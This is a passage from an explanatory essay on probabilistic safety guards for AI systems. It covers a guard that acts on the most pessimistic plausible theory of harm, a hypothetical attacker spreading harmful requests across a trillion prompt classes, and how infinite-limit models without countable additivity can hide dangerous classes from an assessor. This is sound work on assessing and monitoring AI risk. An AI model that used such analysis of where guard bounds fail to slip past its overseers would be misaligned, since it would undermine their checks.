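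The guard multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. In the simpler of the two settings, the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. From then on, the bound holds because the chosen theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's, while its posterior probability is no higher. Its predicted probability of harm must therefore be at least the true one.

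The proof doesn't mention any particular situation, so once the true theory is the most probable, the bound holds in all situations at once. Each theory is also an ordinary countably additive distribution, so a limit on the risk in every situation carries over to the whole. (This last step is again an inference from the theorems on conglomerability.)

Such a guard would work very well in the trillion-class example if it were given the two hypotheses about who was asking. With a limit of 1%, it would refuse every request from class 34 onwards. The probability of harm would fall from 1/2 to about 1 in 60 billion, and the guard would refuse only about one ordinary request in 8.6 billion. It does not need a list of tested classes, because it calculates the risk for whichever class occurs.

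The argument assumes that the true theory has a positive prior probability and that there is enough data for it to become more probable than the others. A guard whose theories included no attacker would approve every request. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posterior probabilities accurately for a real system and how to represent harm.

### Finite systems and infinite models

An obvious objection to using infinite partitions here is that a real AI system runs on a finite computer for a finite time, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs. Conglomerability then holds automatically, and de Finetti's discovery seems to have no bearing on safety.

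The objection is correct about real systems, and it resolves the problem for a case like RobotCorp's, which has only a few branches. But people often use infinite models to approximate large finite systems. For example, language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so it can be simpler to treat the number of prompts as infinite. Whether this causes problems depends on how one takes the limit.

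As the number of classes in the constructed example grows beyond a trillion, the attacker's probability for each class shrinks, so the probability of harm in any particular class, such as class 50, falls towards zero. The overall probability of harm stays at 1/2. There are always later classes in which harm is almost certain, but they lie further out as the number of classes grows. With 10^24 classes, about the first 70 have a probability of harm of roughly 0.001 or less, compared with the first 30 when there are a trillion classes.

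Taking the limit class by class gives Dubins's belief, in which the probability of harm is zero in every class. The limit model therefore has no dangerous classes, although every finite system it approximates has them. An assessor who then applied step 3 would conclude that the system is perfectly safe. A failure of conglomerability in the infinite limit can thus cause a mistake about a finite system when the assessor uses the limit to set the bounds.

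A countably additive model avoids this, because at least one class must have a probability of harm at least as high as the overall one. For example, suppose there are infinitely many classes, and the attacker picks class n with probability 10^−12 × (1 − 10^−12)^(n−1). For the early classes this is almost exactly one in a trillion, so the probabilities of harm in the table hardly change, and harm still has probability 0.999 in class 50.

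Assessors who prefer a model without countable additivity can check it against finite versions of increasing size. If the bound for each particular class keeps falling as the number of classes grows, but the overall probability of harm doesn't, then the low bounds come from the approximation and are not evidence about the real system's safety.
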